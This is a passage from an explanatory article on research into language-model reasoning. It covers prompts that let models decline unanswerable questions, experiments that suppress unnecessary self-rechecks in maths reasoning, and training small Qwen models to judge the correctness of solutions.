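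Both ordinary and reasoning models declined more unanswerable questions with this prompt. Precision, the share of refusals that were justified, did not fall much. Unjustified refusals can still increase when precision holds steady. For example, 45 justified and 5 unjustified refusals give a precision of 90%, and so do 63 and 7. But most models rarely declined answerable questions to begin with, so the trade-off looks better than with the precautionary prompts in Cancer-Myth, which caused many false alarms.

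The researchers doubt that a prompt can repair the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. They may be right about cases where a model doesn't detect that anything is missing. In the ladder example, though, s1.1 had already detected it and only needed to state it. In such cases, the model may mainly need a prompt that allows it to decline to answer, and asking a reasoning model to think harder doesn't do that.

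It is less certain how well the prompt would work in ordinary use, because its list of situations closely follows the test's categories, much as the MAD-Bench paragraph did. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

### How often a recheck finds an error

Many deliberation prompts ask a model to check its work, but reasoning models already do a lot of checking. Long and colleagues studied four models solving competition maths problems, using GPT-5 to label the steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning. These often made up about a third of all steps. In some, which they call rethinks, the model changed strategy. In others, it rechecked an earlier result, such as by repeating a calculation or putting a number back into an equation.

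Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. To test GPT-5's labels, a person independently labelled 1,000 of these reflective steps and found 482 rechecks, of which 54 (11%) corrected an error. But the rate depends on the problems and on how researchers define a recheck. In a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks that the team built for a later experiment, about 30% had found or corrected an error.

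Checking can be useful even if it rarely leads to a correction. If five of 100 intermediate results are wrong, even a perfect checker will confirm the other 95. Rechecks that miss a real error are also labeled as confirmations, so the 85–95% includes some failed checks as well as needless ones.

To see what happens without the rechecks, Long and colleagues trained a small program to detect when a model was about to start one. The program then inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. A selective version first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection and intervened only if more than 80% had been unnecessary.

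| Model | Accuracy, normal | All detected rechecks suppressed | Selected rechecks suppressed | Reasoning shortened by (all / selected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 11% / 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 11% / 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 13% / 9% |

Suppressing every detected recheck lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The individual losses are small, but accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test, so the rechecks probably helped. With selective suppression, average accuracy stayed within one point of normal, a difference that could easily be chance. Selective suppression saved at most 16.8% of the tokens on any one test. The 20.3% saving in the paper's abstract comes from suppressing all the rechecks.

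If all the rechecks these models already make raise scores by only about two points, a prompt that asks for more will probably add little in maths. It could do more in other subjects, and the experiment didn't include pictures. The wording of sentences inserted into the reasoning also mattered. After "No need to check", a model sometimes wrote "Wait" and checked anyway. A sentence that said the matter was settled and told the model to go to the next step worked better.

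### Training a model to judge its own answers

More checking is of little use if the checks are poor, so Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to improve the checks themselves. They trained small Qwen2.5 models in two different ways and compared the results. One version learned to solve maths problems. The other never earned a reward for solving anything and learned only to judge solutions it had written:

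1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares the final answers with the known one.
2. The researchers discard problems on which every attempt failed, then choose equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
3. The model judges whether each answer is right, and earns a reward when its verdict is correct.

The equal numbers in the second step matter. They mean that a model that approves everything earns a reward only half of the time, which discourages the leniency that Jin and colleagues found in medical models. This table gives averages over six maths tests and, in the last three columns, how often each model correctly judged a solution:

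| Model size | Maths accuracy (solving / judging) | Tokens per problem (solving / judging) | Correct verdicts, untrained | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% / 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% / 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% / 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

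The models that learned only to judge answers solved about as many problems as those that had practised solving them, and they wrote much less. The seven-billion-parameter models used about a quarter of the tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues think that these models are better at recognising when a solution is going wrong and so make fewer useless checks. Judging an answer may also simply be maths practice, because the model often has to work through the problem to reach a verdict.

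Training to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse. The largest model, however, judged almost as well after training to solve as after training to judge. Its average also obscures some tests on which training to judge led to lower scores. On AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, the version trained to judge scored 11.7% and the version trained to solve scored 18.1%, although the order was reversed on AIME 2024.

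The models in the table judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The results may overstate how well these models catch their own mistakes, since the medical models were especially lenient towards answers they had written. Even after training, the best of the three misjudged about three solutions in ten.

A user can't get this kind of improvement from a prompt, because it comes from training, which needs thousands of problems with known answers. Maths is convenient because a program can check an answer by comparing two numbers. For picture descriptions, developers would first need a reliable way to label the model's mistakes.
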